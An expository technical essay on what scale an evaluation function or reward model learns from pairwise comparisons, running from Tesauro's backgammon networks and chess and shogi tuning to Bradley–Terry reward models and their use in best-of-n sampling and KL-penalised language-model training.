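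By 1992 Tesauro had noted that an evaluation function can choose moves correctly if it gets the sign of the difference right for each pair of positions, and that many functions do this with "widely varying degrees of prediction accuracy". His example with the two networks illustrates this, although he applied it to choosing moves and not to the cube.

### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, Tesauro's next program, learned from the results of games that it played against itself. At the end of a game, the training moves the network's last estimate towards the actual result. Earlier in the game, it moves each estimate towards the next one, on the assumption that a later estimate is usually better informed. Tesauro used a version of this method called TD(λ), which Richard Sutton had proposed in 1988. It changes the weights after each move by

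α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Pₖ, with k running from 1 to t.

Here Pₜ is the estimate at step t, ∇Pₖ is how the estimate at step k changes with each weight, and α scales the weight changes. λ, between 0 and 1, determines how strongly a new error also corrects older estimates.

The results of real games fix the zero and unit that comparisons leave open. TD-Gammon's network has four outputs, for White or Black winning a plain game or a gammon. If we call White's estimated chances p₁ (plain win) and p₂ (gammon), and Black's p₃ and p₄, White's expected payoff is

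p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄.

The program plays the move with the best expected payoff. Its training didn't include the doubling cube. Tesauro later added a doubling formula from the 1970s and fed the network's estimates into it. A comparison network's scores would have made no sense as inputs to that formula.

Tesauro compared the two kinds of training using networks given only the raw position of the checkers. The best self-taught network won 66.2 per cent of 10,000 games against Gammontool, and the best network trained on expert choices won 59.4 per cent. When the two played each other, the self-taught network won 55 per cent. Yet the expert-trained networks had matched the expert's choices more often on test positions. The self-taught network had also trained on far more positions, so the result doesn't show that the extra information in the scores caused its stronger play. Tesauro also suspected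 that a network that imitates an expert may steer into complicated positions it can't handle, whereas one that learns from its own games is at least trained on the positions it reaches.

Later versions added hand-designed features and came close to the best human players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

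TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although good moves often depend on much smaller differences. Tesauro explains that the positions after two candidate moves look very similar, so the network makes nearly the same error on both, and the errors cancel when the program compares the moves. In earlier experiments on simple endgames, where he could calculate the exact winning chances, the estimates kept improving throughout training, but the choice of moves usually peaked and then got worse.

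When a program is offered a double, it has to compare its estimate of the position with a fixed loss, so there is no second estimate whose error could cancel the first. Robertie's main criticisms of TD-Gammon were minor technical errors in the endgame and minor errors with the cube. According to the web page *the neural net backgammon programs*, Kit Woolsey, another leading player, confirmed that TD-Gammon accepts too many doubles in certain positions because it underestimates its risk of losing a gammon. By the formula above, underestimating that risk by 10 percentage points makes a program accept doubles when its winning chances are 5 points too low.

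Experts saw the same pattern in rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times and averages the results. They trusted rollouts by intermediate programs for choosing moves in most normal positions, but trusted them less for doubling decisions.

A program can also learn from games without learning probabilities. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair made random changes to a network's weights and adjusted the network towards any changed version that won enough games against it. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, notes that the resulting scores are unrelated to the expected result and are used only to choose between legal moves. Pollack and Blair's networks won 40 to 45 per cent of games against Pubeval, a standard test opponent that Tesauro had created with comparison training. A comparable self-taught network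 from 1992 won nearly 56 per cent. Tesauro attributed the difference to how well the methods learned complex patterns, so it isn't evidence that ordinal scores make a program play badly.

### Chess and shogi

Chess has neither dice nor a doubling cube, so the information missing from comparisons matters less there. The idea of fitting an evaluation function to expert moves predates Neurogammon. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* page, Arthur Samuel described it for his checkers program in 1967. He measured how often a feature rated some other move above the expert's. Thomas Nitsche applied the idea to chess in 1982, and Tony Marsland extended it in 1985. Tesauro published his own version of comparison training for chess in 2001.

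In shogi, Kunihito Hoki used a similar method for his program Bonanza, and later refined it with Tomoyuki Kaneko. For each position in a collection of expert games, the program runs a short minimax search on every legal move. The training then adjusts the evaluation function to make the expert's move score higher than the others. The training compares the positions that the searches lead to, not just those immediately after the moves, so it tunes the function for use in a search.

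Minimax needs only the order of positions, so the developers don't have to know what winning chance a score represents, although the unit still has to suit the program's pruning margins. Other chess researchers have tuned evaluation functions using Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

An evaluator that ranks moves as an expert does won't necessarily play well. The developers of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, fitted its chess evaluation function to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games. They found that agreeing with grandmasters more often didn't necessarily mean playing better.

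## What scale a reward model learns from comparisons

Engineers usually build a reward model from a trained language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. This number is the score r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x. To train the reward model, they have a language model write two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Tesauro trained his backgammon network in much the same way, but on one expert's choices. A reward model learns from many people who make mistakes and disagree, which is why its scores might contain more than a ranking of the responses.

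### From choices to scores

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out the assumptions behind the usual method. Each response has a true score, but a labeller judges it with some error b. Given two responses with true scores r₁ and r₂, the labeller picks the first if r₁ + b₁ is greater than r₂ + b₂, or equivalently if

r₁ − r₂ > b₂ − b₁.

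Suppose the difference between the errors follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. Then the labeller picks the first response with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most probable. If y⁺ is the response that a labeller chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, that means minimising the sum, over all labelled pairs, of

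−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

Training on each label raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the model had assigned to the opposite choice, so a label the model already rated as likely changes the scores little.

Suppose labellers compare the same two responses many times and choose the first with frequency p. If the gap is currently d, the labels for the first response push it up with total strength p(1 − σ(d)), and the others push it down with strength (1 − p)σ(d). These balance when σ(d) = p, which gives

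d = log(p / (1 − p)).

A frequency of 73 per cent becomes a gap of about 1.0, 88 per cent a gap of 2.0, and 99 per cent a gap of 4.6. The gaps must also add up, so if 73 per cent of labellers prefer A to B and 73 per cent prefer B to C, the model puts A and C 2.0 apart and predicts that 88 per cent will prefer A to C. A ranking alone would not give that percentage. At 100 per cent the formula has no finite answer, and the gap keeps growing until the engineers stop the training.

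### The zero and the unit

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score leaves the training loss unchanged, as in Tesauro's network. Since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 3 and 2, and two answers to a legal question 1 and 0. Adding 10 to both legal scores gives the same loss, so the labels provide no reason to think the better cooking answer is better than the better legal one. A trained network still outputs a definite score for each answer, but the general level of the scores for each prompt comes from the network's starting weights and how it generalises.

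Sun and colleagues consider asking labellers to compare responses to different prompts, and their theoretical analysis favours it. Such comparisons would fix each prompt's constant relative to the others, but it isn't obvious what a labeller should mean by calling a recipe better than an explanation of tenancy law.

The unit of a reward model's scores depends on how often labellers err. Let β measure how reliably labellers notice a difference, so that they pick the first response with probability σ(β(r₁ − r₂)). Doubling β and halving every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can determine the product βr but not r. The usual loss sets β to 1, which makes one unit the gap at which 73 per cent of labels favour the better response. If more careful labellers double β, the share of labels favouring the better response rises from 73 to 88 per cent for the same pair, and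 the fitted gap rises from 1 to 2.

### What unlimited comparisons would determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much of a reward function different kinds of data can determine, even in unlimited amounts. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the decision that someone wants to base on it. The data are sufficient for the decision if

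f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

All the reward functions that fit the data must lead to the same decision. This requirement applies Stevens's test for scales to reward functions.

The theorems are about an agent that passes through a series of states and takes an action in each. Going from state s to s′ by action a earns a reward R(s, a, s′), and each further step multiplies the value of rewards by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The return of a trajectory, meaning a whole course of events, is

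G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A chatbot that answers one prompt is the simplest case, with a single step and a return equal to the reward.

Suppose labellers compare fragments of trajectories and always choose the one with the higher return. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes their choices. In some environments, neither does any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero. In others, the choices determine everything about the rewards except their unit. Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice also returns 1 + γ, so it ties with taking the second action once. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, much as a tie in a standard gamble fixes a utility. The rewards of a chatbot's alternative answers don't add up in this way, so perfect comparisons between answers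 reveal only the order of their rewards.

Now suppose the labellers make errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann noise. They choose trajectory 2 over trajectory 1 with probability

P = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)].

Solving this for the difference between the returns gives

G₂ − G₁ = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P)).

If β is known, comparisons of complete trajectories determine all returns up to a shared additive constant, but they don't fully determine the rewards of individual steps. Replacing R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for some function Φ of the states, changes the return only by −Φ of the starting state, because the other terms cancel along the trajectory. If Φ is the same for all starting states, this change doesn't affect the comparisons. Comparisons also can't determine the rewards of steps that the agent can never reach.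 If labellers compare fragments as well, the returns are determined without the unknown constant, because labellers can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero.

In the last case, labellers choose between lotteries over trajectories and always take the one with the higher expected return. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, their choices determine the returns up to a positive affine transformation.

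| Data | Returns G′ that fit as well as G |
|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons of single responses | any strictly increasing function of G |
| Comparisons with Boltzmann noise, β known | G + k |
| Comparisons with Boltzmann noise, β unknown | cG + k, with c > 0 |
| Choices between lotteries | cG + k, with c > 0 |

The third row follows from the second because an unknown β leaves the unit undetermined. The third row also matches the fourth, so if the Bradley–Terry model is right, comparisons of responses to one prompt seem to provide all the information needed to choose between lotteries. Skalse and colleagues also find that comparisons with Boltzmann noise are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but error-free comparisons may not be enough if the environment involves chance.

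But the theorems assume that the same quantity, G, determines both how often labellers err and how they choose between lotteries. The utilities inferred from choice frequencies can differ from those inferred from choices between lotteries, even for the same outcomes, and no comparison of two responses without lotteries can show whether they do.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but average score and chance of winning rank two policies differently. Three responses have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20 (the logarithms of 1, 2 and 9). One policy always gives the middle response, while the other gives the worst with probability 2/3 and the best with probability 1/3. The second policy has the higher average score, 0.73 to 0.69, but labellers comparing a response from each would prefer the first policy's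 with probability 50/99. The comparisons don't determine whether a developer should maximise the average score or the chance of winning.

### Why errors can help

Labels with errors can reveal more about the size of gaps in quality than perfect ones. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and B is far better than C. Perfect labellers choose A over B and B over C every time, so their choices don't show which gap is larger. Labellers who make errors might choose A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 99 per cent of the time, which gives gaps of 0.4 and 4.6 in log-odds.

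Similarly, a perfect pair of scales shows only which of two parcels is heavier. If the scales tremble, the lighter parcel will sometimes seem heavier, and someone who repeats the weighing can estimate the difference in weight from how often this happens. But to convert that frequency into grams, they have to know how the scales tremble.

Skalse and colleagues also warn that their results for noisy comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise". The results assume unlimited data too, so that labellers compare every pair many times. Many other kinds of noise don't reveal how much better one response is than another. For example, if labellers pressed the wrong button 10 per cent of the time whatever they were comparing, the better response would win 90 per cent of the time, whether it was slightly or far better.

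### Other kinds of noise

Sun and colleagues also derive the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which is the main alternative to the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the difference between the errors follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, so the same frequencies give different gaps. The last column below shows Thurstone's gaps multiplied by a constant that makes the two models agree at 73 per cent.

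| Frequency | Bradley–Terry gap | Thurstone gap | Thurstone gap, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 1.17 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 3.78 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 5.02 |

No choice of unit makes the two columns agree, so the two scales are not positive affine transformations of each other. This difference can change a decision. Suppose 88 per cent of labellers prefer A to B, and 99 per cent prefer B to C. If C scores 0 and A scores 1, B scores 0.70 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.66 under Thurstone's. A gamble with a 68 per cent chance of A and a 32 per cent chance of C has an average score of 0.68 under both models. A program that chooses the option with the higher average score would therefore take B under the Bradley–Terry model and the gamble under Thurstone's.

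In principle the data can show which model is right, because the score gaps between A and B and between B and C must add up to the gap between A and C. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 88 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 89. But telling 88 from 89 per cent with reasonable confidence would take more than 4,000 labels comparing A with C, even if the other two frequencies were known exactly. Sun and colleagues say that people prefer the Bradley–Terry formula because it fits better and is mathematically convenient. The evidence that it fits better comes from work on rating chess players, which isn't strong evidence about people who label chatbot answers.

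Careless labellers distort the scale more than the choice between these two models does. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula but guess at random on a tenth of the pairs. The order stays the same, but the largest gaps shrink the most. A true frequency of 99 per cent appears in the data as 94.1 per cent, and the fitted gap falls from 4.6 to 2.8. At a true frequency of 73 per cent, the gap falls only from 0.99 to 0.88.

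### One label per pair

So far each frequency has come from many labels of the same pair. Sun and colleagues point out that, in practice, labellers compare each response with only one other, and only once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. They contrast this sparse labelling with the public contests that rank chatbots, where 130 models had played more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 per model.

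A single label doesn't show how often labellers would prefer one response to the other, and a network that fitted each pair separately would make every score gap as large as possible. A reward model avoids this only because it scores similar texts similarly. It computes each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a prompt and a response. If labellers prefer the shorter answer in 730 of 1,000 otherwise similar pairs, the model learns to score the shorter answer about 1 higher. In the simplest version, which dates from 1973, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting the model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

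The distances therefore depend on which pairs the network treats as alike. Suppose the shorter answer wins 50 per cent of the time in half of those 1,000 pairs and 96 per cent of the time in the other half. The true gaps are 0 and 3.2, which average 1.6. A network that doesn't distinguish the two halves fits the average win rate, 73 per cent, and learns a gap of 1.0 for every pair. This differs from the average gap because the gap is not a linear function of the win rate.

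Sun and colleagues prove that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, if the true preferences vary smoothly with the embedding and training comes close enough to the best fit. This guarantee is weakest for large reward gaps. Predicting 99 per cent when the truth is 99.9 is an error of only 0.9 percentage points, but it makes the reward gap 4.6 instead of 6.9.

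### A different unit for each prompt

The derivation also assumes that the errors have the same spread for every prompt. But labellers probably find some prompts much easier to judge than others. If β depends on the prompt, they choose the first response with probability

σ(βₓ(r₁ − r₂)),

and the fitted scores approach βₓr instead of r. Each prompt then has its own unit as well as its own zero.

For example, suppose 99 per cent of labellers choose the right answer to a sum over a wrong one, but only 60 per cent choose a safe answer about drug interactions over a dangerous one, because few know enough to tell which is safe. The fitted reward gaps are 4.6 and 0.4. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but on its scale correcting the sum is worth about eleven times as much as avoiding the dangerous advice.

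More labels of the same kind can't reveal the problem, because labellers would produce exactly the same comparisons whether they found the medical question hard to judge or the two medical answers were almost equally good. A developer would need other information to tell these cases apart, such as labels from doctors or answers to a direct question about how much the difference matters.

### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

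Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. Their data consist of a prompt, a winning response and a losing one. They show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser come independently from two separate sources. The score is then

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)],

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the two sources produce the response. Conversely, whenever the model fits a set of preferences, two such sources could have produced the same preferences.

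Developers can create data of this kind by having a strong language model write all the winners and a weak one write all the losers. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, but a response that the strong model is four times as likely to write as the weak one scores log 4, or about 1.4, whatever its quality. If the strong model uses bullet points more often, bullet points raise the score. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the distances between scores measure differences in quality. Pukdee and colleagues add that the Bradley–Terry model may fit poorly if someone produces the winners by editing the losers, because the two responses are then not independent.

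When the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, the training still finds the closest version of it. Let p be the true probability that the first response in a pair wins, and q the probability that the model predicts. Apart from terms that don't depend on the scores, the training minimises the average over pairs of

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the developers chose to compare.

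Munos and colleagues study this dependence when both responses in each comparison come from the same policy. They prove that the fitted model gives each response the correct average win rate against the policy's responses, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. They also prove that if the model gets any pair wrong, some other policy that can produce the same responses, but with different probabilities, would lead to different score gaps.

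The labellers who press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time show how large the effect can be. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. The better response then wins 90 per cent of the time in every pair, including A against C. No Bradley–Terry scores fit this exactly, because scores that match the first two pairs would have A beating C nearly 99 per cent of the time. The table gives the best-fitting score gaps for three policies.

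| How often the policy produces A, B and C | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | B's score if C is 0 and A is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally often | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.50 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.90 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.68 | 1.90 | 0.74 |

The labellers behave the same way in every row, and the order is always right, but B's position between A and C depends on which responses the policy produces. A program that averages these scores would rank B above an even chance of A or C in the last row, and below it in the middle row. Training a language model makes some responses more common, so new comparisons can change the scale even if people's preferences stay the same. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers have to retrain the reward model after each round of training.

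More data do not remove this kind of error, even when the learned scores converge. Pukdee and colleagues created two artificial sets of preferences that have the same best-fitting scores, but only one set follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that follows the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other.

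Comparisons can also fail to give a consistent order. Munos and colleagues describe three people who each rank three responses consistently, yet two of them prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. If all three responses are equally common, each wins half of its comparisons on average, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores.

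### Alternatives

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to pick out good responses, so it should be enough to learn the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, which preserves the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. They propose training an ordinary classifier as an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model. Learning only the order is reasonable for choosing the best of several responses, but not for comparing average rewards.

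If only the order matters, the distances between scores can be chosen to make the order easier to learn. In another test with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ranks before generating the comparisons. A network trained on these comparisons learned the order substantially better than one trained on comparisons from the original scores, especially when there were few comparisons. Even spacing helps because items with close scores are the easiest to put in the wrong order.

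Munos and colleagues replace the scores with a network that takes both responses as input and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. The network can represent cyclic preferences, and with unlimited data its estimates don't depend on which pairs the developers sampled. Choosing a policy then becomes a game, like the penalty kick, and each side's payoff is its probability of winning a comparison. These payoffs are cardinal without any assumption about labelling errors, because each comparison has only two outcomes.

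*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps a scale but replaces the single score with a probability for each of a fixed set of ratings. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that a rating drawn for the first is higher than one drawn for the second:

Pr(y₁ beats y₂) = Σₛ p₁(s) · Pr(rating of y₂ < s).

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case of the continuous version in which ratings follow a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. The new model can also represent disagreement, for instance by assigning high probability to both very low and very high ratings of the same response.

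This formula uses only the order of the ratings, as Borda scores do in ordinal tree search. Taking the mean of such a distribution therefore assumes distances between ratings that the comparisons didn't supply.

To give the ratings a fixed meaning, the paper labels some responses "good", "normal" or "bad" and trains the model to put its probabilities in the matching part of the scale. If labellers use the three words consistently, this can make up for the missing zero, because a developer can set one threshold for acceptable answers and apply it to every prompt. The labels don't establish whether the step from bad to normal is as large as the step from normal to good.

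The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier reward models on four benchmarks. Adding the quality labels raised or lowered the average score by less than one point. This isn't surprising, because such benchmarks mostly test whether a model ranks responses correctly, while the quality labels mainly add information about how good each response is.

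## One reward model, two uses: picking the best sample and training a policy

Developers mainly use a finished reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several responses a language model writes to a prompt, or to train the language model itself. Picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them, so any distortion in those distances can affect the trained model.

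### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the top score. As with a single White move in minimax, applying a strictly increasing transformation to the scores never changes which response has the top score.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no reward model does better at best-of-n than one that ranks every pair of responses correctly. Best-of-n can only return one of the n candidates, and such a model always picks the best one.

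Suppose a language model has three equally likely responses to a prompt, and they score 0, 1 and 2. With n = 4, the user gets the worst response only if all four samples are the worst one, which has a probability of 1/81. At least one sample is the best response with probability 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 0.80, which leaves a probability of 0.19 for the middle one. Changing the scores to 0, 1 and 4 changes none of these probabilities. But the choice of n depends on the distances between scores, because the expected improvement has to justify drawing more samples.

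### Training with a KL penalty

Training changes the policy, the rule that gives each possible response a probability. If it only maximised the average score, the best policy would always give the top-scoring response. Developers usually want the model to keep what it learned earlier, and they don't trust the scores that far. So they charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before this stage. For one prompt, training then maximises

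average of r(y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. β is now the weight of the penalty, not the labellers' reliability as in the last section.

To find the best policy, let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Writing out the divergence and rearranging turns the objective into

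β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. The table applies this formula and best-of-4 to the three equally likely responses.

| Scores | β | Best-of-4 | Penalised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 1 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
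| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.80 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 |

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the policy, so it doesn't matter that comparisons leave each prompt's zero arbitrary. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so a developer can undo it by doubling β. But no choice of β makes the scores 0, 1 and 4 give the same policy as 0, 1 and 2. Penalised training therefore needs a cardinal scale and a β that suits its unit. The distances between scores matter less as β gets smaller, because π* then puts nearly all its probability on the top response.

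A single β can't correct for a unit that differs between prompts. In the last section's example, 99 per cent of labellers chose the right answer to a sum, and 60 per cent chose the safe answer about drug interactions. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either answer to each prompt. With β = 1, the trained model gives the right and safe answers at those same rates, 99 and 60 per cent, because for two equally likely responses the formula for π* is the Bradley–Terry formula. Best-of-4 would return the safe answer 94 per cent of the time, since it fails only if all four samples are dangerous.

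### The case for learning only the order

Sun and colleagues base their case for learning only the order on ordinary classification. Engineers happily use neural networks that pick the right class even when the probabilities they report are overconfident. In the same way, a reward model doesn't have to predict how often labellers will prefer one response to another. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, it is enough that for any two responses

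[r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)] · [r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)] > 0.

Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. Nobody can check it directly, because the true rewards are unknown and the labels contain errors. But they prove that a reward model that agrees with nearly all the labels probably also gets nearly all of the true order right, provided that labellers are more reliable on pairs whose true rewards are further apart and that most pairs are easy enough.

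To train their classifier, they split each labelled pair into two examples, a response that won and a response that lost. The classifier learns to predict whether a response won from that response alone, and its log-odds serve as the score. It therefore estimates a response's chance of beating a random opponent instead of a particular one. Engineers can use any standard classifier for this, including one built from decision trees.

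Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two sets of conversations, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model labelled the pairs and supplied the "true" scores for the evaluation. Each newly trained reward model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500. The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley–Terry models, whether they were trained on 5,000 labelled pairs or as many as 40,000. Their results also worsened less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38 per cent. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

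In the same experiments, comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality. However, the simulated labeller gives every response a number, whereas a person would have to decide what it means for a response to one prompt to be better than a response to another.

None of these runs trained a language model on the scores. Sun and colleagues used best-of-n throughout, partly because running PPO, a standard training algorithm, thousands of times would have taken too much compute. Getting the distances between scores wrong doesn't affect a method's best-of-n results if the order is right, so the runs don't test whether order is enough for training.

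### Where order stops being enough

Order consistency is enough for choosing the best response to one prompt. It would also be enough for training if there were no KL penalty, the model could adjust its answer to each prompt separately, and training continued until it reached the best policy. That policy would give the top-ranked response to every prompt, however far apart the rewards were. Real training usually fails to meet at least one of these conditions, and a KL penalty alone makes the gaps between rewards matter.

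Limited capacity has a similar effect. One network answers every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. Suppose a model must be either brief on every prompt or thorough on every prompt. Brief answers score 2 on one prompt and 0 on another, while thorough answers score 1 and 0.5. Brief answers have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.75. Replacing every score with its square root keeps all four in the same order, but thorough answers now have the higher average, 0.85 compared with 0.71. A model that could choose separately for each prompt would be brief on the first and thorough on the second with either set of scores. The next section covers the evidence on such trade-offs.

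Developers also stop training long before the policy is the best possible, so it matters how fast the scores move it.

### Same ranking, different speed

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, change a model's weights in the direction that raises the average score. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Increasing the number for response y then raises the average score at the rate

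π(y) · [r(y) − r̄],

where r̄ is the current average. If all the likely responses score close to r̄, every one of these rates is close to zero. Training then barely moves the policy, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which is the average of [r(y) − r̄]² over the policy's own responses. Let V be its average over the training prompts at the start of training. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

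V^(−1/3).

This holds whether one measures the gain with the reward model or the true reward. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof has to show that the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly.

For the simplest kind of policy, they also prove that at almost any level of ranking accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others take arbitrarily long. Even a reward model with a perfect ranking can be arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the likely responses. A model that ranks almost every pair wrong can still train the policy quickly if it scores one very good response far above the rest. These theorems assume exact gradients and show only that such reward models exist, not that accurate ones tend to be slow.

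The experiments used the language model Pythia-2.8B. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of comparisons that came from Pythia's own responses. They made a sixth by compressing the distances between ArmoRM's scores without changing the order of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so they put all the models on a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained models, ArmoRM and its compressed version.

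| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses, and 0.94 with a measure that averaged variance and accuracy. The negative correlation means little because the comparison covered only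 a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly.

Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With the learned models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall, because the policy started to exploit errors in the scores. In tests with four public reward models and several language models, high variance wasn't enough on its own. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model.

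### Transforming the scores before training

If the distances affect training and comparisons determine them only under strong assumptions, a developer might as well choose distances that suit the purpose. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) look for the best increasing transformation of Bradley–Terry scores. They consider one response that people prefer to a reference answer 99 per cent of the time and another that they prefer 99.9 per cent of the time. The raw scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1, training multiplies the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's by ten. If the reference answer is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

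Wang and colleagues instead call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference answer, and want training to multiply each response's probability by its chance of being good. Penalised training takes the exponential of the scores, so with β = 1 the right score is the logarithm of that chance:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

The factor of ten becomes 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Far below the reference answer, u rises in step with r, but above it u soon flattens out, so training concentrates on poor responses. Subtracting the reference score also removes each prompt's arbitrary zero, which would otherwise affect the result of any non-linear transformation. Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal, such as "I can't answer that", as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the score that 85 per cent of the starting model's responses fall below.

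The transformation also changes how two reward models combine. Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of being helpful enough and a 90 per cent chance of being harmless enough, and another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Their raw scores have the same sum. After the transformation, the first response is ahead by a factor of 1.8, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45. Multiplying the chances assumes that the two judgments are independent for any given response.

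In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed scores gave higher win rates at the same distance from the starting model. Other language models, rather than people, judged which responses won.

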